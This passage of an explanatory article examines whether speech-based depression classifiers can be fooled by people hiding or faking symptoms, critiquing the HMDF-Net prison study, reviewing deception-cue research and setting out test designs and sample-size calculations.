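Speakers who change their voice may leave other evidence unchanged, such as their words or facial movements. *HMDF-Net* (Xu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) combined voice, words and video from 76 inmates at three correctional institutions in eastern China. Psychiatrists had diagnosed depression in 19 of them. Each inmate spent about 15 minutes describing pictures, answering questions and reading aloud.

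The team used 68 inmates to develop the system, setting some aside for testing each time. Sixteen of the 68 were depressed, so a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would have been right for 76% of them.

| Evidence used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Voice (wav2vec 2.0) | 51.8% |
| Words (BERT) | 69.5% |
| Face (VGG19) | 77.6% |
| All three | 86.7% |

The combined system correctly classified seven of the eight inmates kept aside for a final test, including all three who were depressed. The exact 95% confidence interval for this accuracy runs from 47% to nearly 100%. Xu and colleagues agree that the test is too small to show how the system would perform elsewhere.

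Xu and colleagues attribute the poor result for voice partly to background noise and partly to inmates hiding their emotions. But they recorded everyone in a quiet interview room, and they neither asked inmates to hide their emotions nor measured who did. The combined system gave an average weight of 48% to the face, 32% to the words and 20% to the voice. They take this as a sign that faces are valuable for detecting concealment, but the weights show only which evidence the network used. They write in their limitations section that performance drops markedly when inmates deliberately suppress their emotions, but they give no figures.

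The paper also claims that people would find it "biomechanically challenging" to control their face, the jitter in their voice and their choice of negative words at the same time. It cites a study of faces, *Automatic decoding of facial movements reveals deceptive pain expressions* (Bartlett, Littlewort and colleagues, 2014), which explains that different brain pathways control spontaneous and deliberate expressions. According to UC San Diego's *computers spot false faces better than people*, faked expressions of pain differed from real ones in how the face moved over time, and no single muscle revealed the faking. *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment*, a review, reports that software was 85% accurate at telling faked pain from real pain, compared with 55% for trained observers.

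Those results suggest that software can detect some performances that people miss. They don't show that controlling the face makes the voice harder to control, and choosing positive words isn't a biomechanical task. Xu and colleagues also claim that systems using one kind of evidence are especially vulnerable, citing an experiment on lying by Kirchhübel and Howard. According to *Revisiting Deception in Breonna Taylor's Case*, that experiment recorded ten speakers and found no significant link between deception and pitch, loudness or formants. Managing several channels at once may well take more attention, but neither study measured this.

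Adding a second source of evidence, such as face analysis, protects best against faking if different people can fool each source. If 40% of speakers could fool the voice analysis and 40% could fool the face analysis, and the two abilities were unrelated, only 16% could fool both. If the same people could fool both, the figure would still be 40%. A clinic that followed up anyone flagged by either analysis would also get more false alarms. Two independent tests that each cleared 85% of healthy people would together clear only 72%.

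Xu and colleagues propose also measuring signals that people can't easily control, such as variation in heart rate. This would require a sensor, and exercise, caffeine, medication and anxiety about the test can all affect the readings. They haven't yet tested whether these measurements would help detect depression in people who hide it.

### Flagging speech that sounds unnatural

Software could reject recordings that differ greatly from its training data or that seem performed. This might work well against whispering, silly voices or speaking through a plastic tube, which all sound unusual. Detecting someone who sounds a little more cheerful than they feel is much harder.

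Research on lying suggests that speech contains few reliable signs of deception. *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* describes an analysis by Sporer and Schwandt that combined 41 studies and examined nine possible signs, including speech rate and pauses. Only two were reliably linked to lying. Liars spoke at a slightly higher pitch (by 0.268 standard deviations) and took slightly longer to answer (by 0.177 standard deviations). If half the statements were lies and pitch were normally distributed, software using pitch alone would be right about 55% of the time.

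The signs people associate with lying can be more common in honest speech. In *Cues to Lying May be Deceptive*, Loy, Rohde and Corley (2018) had speakers try to mislead a partner about the location of hidden treasure. Listeners were suspicious of speech that suggested mental difficulty, but speakers were less likely to produce it when lying. Software trained on listeners' suspicions could therefore classify practised liars as honest and flag honest people who hesitate. Zhang's board-game players, by contrast, paused more when they lied.

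The people a detector is most likely to wrongly flag as pretending include those with unfamiliar accents, colds, stammers, damaged vocal folds or voices trained for the stage. Suppose 20 people in 1,000 are pretending, and a detector flags 60% of them and 5% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 12 people and wrongly flag 49. If the 5% rate were higher for people with speech disorders, they would make up a disproportionate share of those wrongly flagged.

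A flag would do less harm if it led only to a request for another recording or a conversation with a clinician. It would be weak grounds for noting in someone's file that they had tried to deceive.

### How to test a classifier against pretending speakers

Testing any of these defences requires recordings of people who are trying to fool a classifier. The classifier must not have been trained on recordings of the same speakers. A clinical interview should establish who is depressed, and researchers should promise that no employer, insurer or court will see the result. *Method Matters* notes that new mothers often underreport postpartum depression because they fear losing custody of their babies. If participants also hid their depression in the interview, the test would count successful concealment as correct classification.

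Researchers should record both depressed and healthy people speaking naturally, trying to sound well, and trying to sound depressed. Recordings of healthy people trying to sound well would show how effort alone changes the voice, which the 2015 concealment experiment couldn't measure. Recordings of depressed people exaggerating their symptoms would also be useful, since some patients may do this.

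The questions have to be equally emotional in every condition, and the order should vary between speakers. *Method Matters* used factual questions, such as how patients travelled to the clinic and what they were wearing, whose answers reveal little about mood. A test should also include more personal questions and a reading task. In Gerczuk's study, the average correlation with mood was 0.435 for answers about feelings, 0.226 when people expressed a positive thought and 0.192 when they read questions aloud. The words spoken may explain much of that gap, so researchers should report the tasks separately.

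Speakers can't forget what they have learned about a classifier, so the uninformed attempts have to come first. But people also improve with practice. To separate the two effects, researchers could randomly divide the speakers after the first session:

| Session | Informed group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Natural speech, then pretending without guidance | The same |
| 2 | Pretending after learning which features matter | Pretending again without guidance |
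| 3 | Pretending after practising with the score | Pretending again without guidance |
| 4, a few weeks later | Natural speech, then pretending without a reminder | The same |

Paying speakers for each success would give them a reason to try. The last session would show whether the skill lasts and whether the classifier's results for natural speech are stable. Researchers would also need some people to pretend from their first recording to test a baseline defence.

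Researchers should report results at the product's normal threshold and again at a fixed false-positive rate. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of depressed speakers whether or not they try to sound well, but flags 20% of healthy speakers who talk naturally and 45% of those who try to sound well. It may only be detecting effort, even though the steady 80% looks like perfect resistance. To see how much sensitivity is left, researchers could reset the threshold so that it flags 20% of the healthy speakers who are trying to sound well. They would need about 246 healthy speakers to estimate a 20% false-positive rate to within five percentage points either way.

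### How many depressed speakers a test needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 65% when depressed people try to sound well. The same people record both voices, the test uses the usual 5% significance level in both directions, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of speakers is approximately

n = [1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − d²)]² ÷ d²

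where d is the fall in sensitivity, 0.15, and D is the share of speakers whose result changes in either direction. D matters because some people will go from cleared to flagged by chance or because their performance backfires.

| Flagged naturally, cleared when pretending | Cleared naturally, flagged when pretending | Depressed speakers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 50 |
| 20% | 5% | 85 |
| 28% | 13% | 141 |

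The last row makes the least favourable assumption here, that a speaker's two results are unrelated. The middle row is a reasonable basis for planning, but a small pilot study could give a better estimate of D. If 15% of participants dropped out between recordings, researchers would have to recruit 100 people to end up with 85.

Comparing the informed group with the comparison group takes more people because each speaker is in only one group. To detect a difference between a sensitivity of 50% among informed speakers and 65% among the others, with the same significance level and power, researchers would need about 170 depressed speakers in each group. The 2015 experiment had eight depressed speakers who tried to sound healthy.

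Extra recordings from the same people can't substitute for recordings from more people. Xu and colleagues divided their interviews into 1,216 segments, but these came from only 76 inmates, 19 of them depressed. People differ widely in their control over their voices, so sixteen segments from one person mostly show how well that person's voice fools the software.
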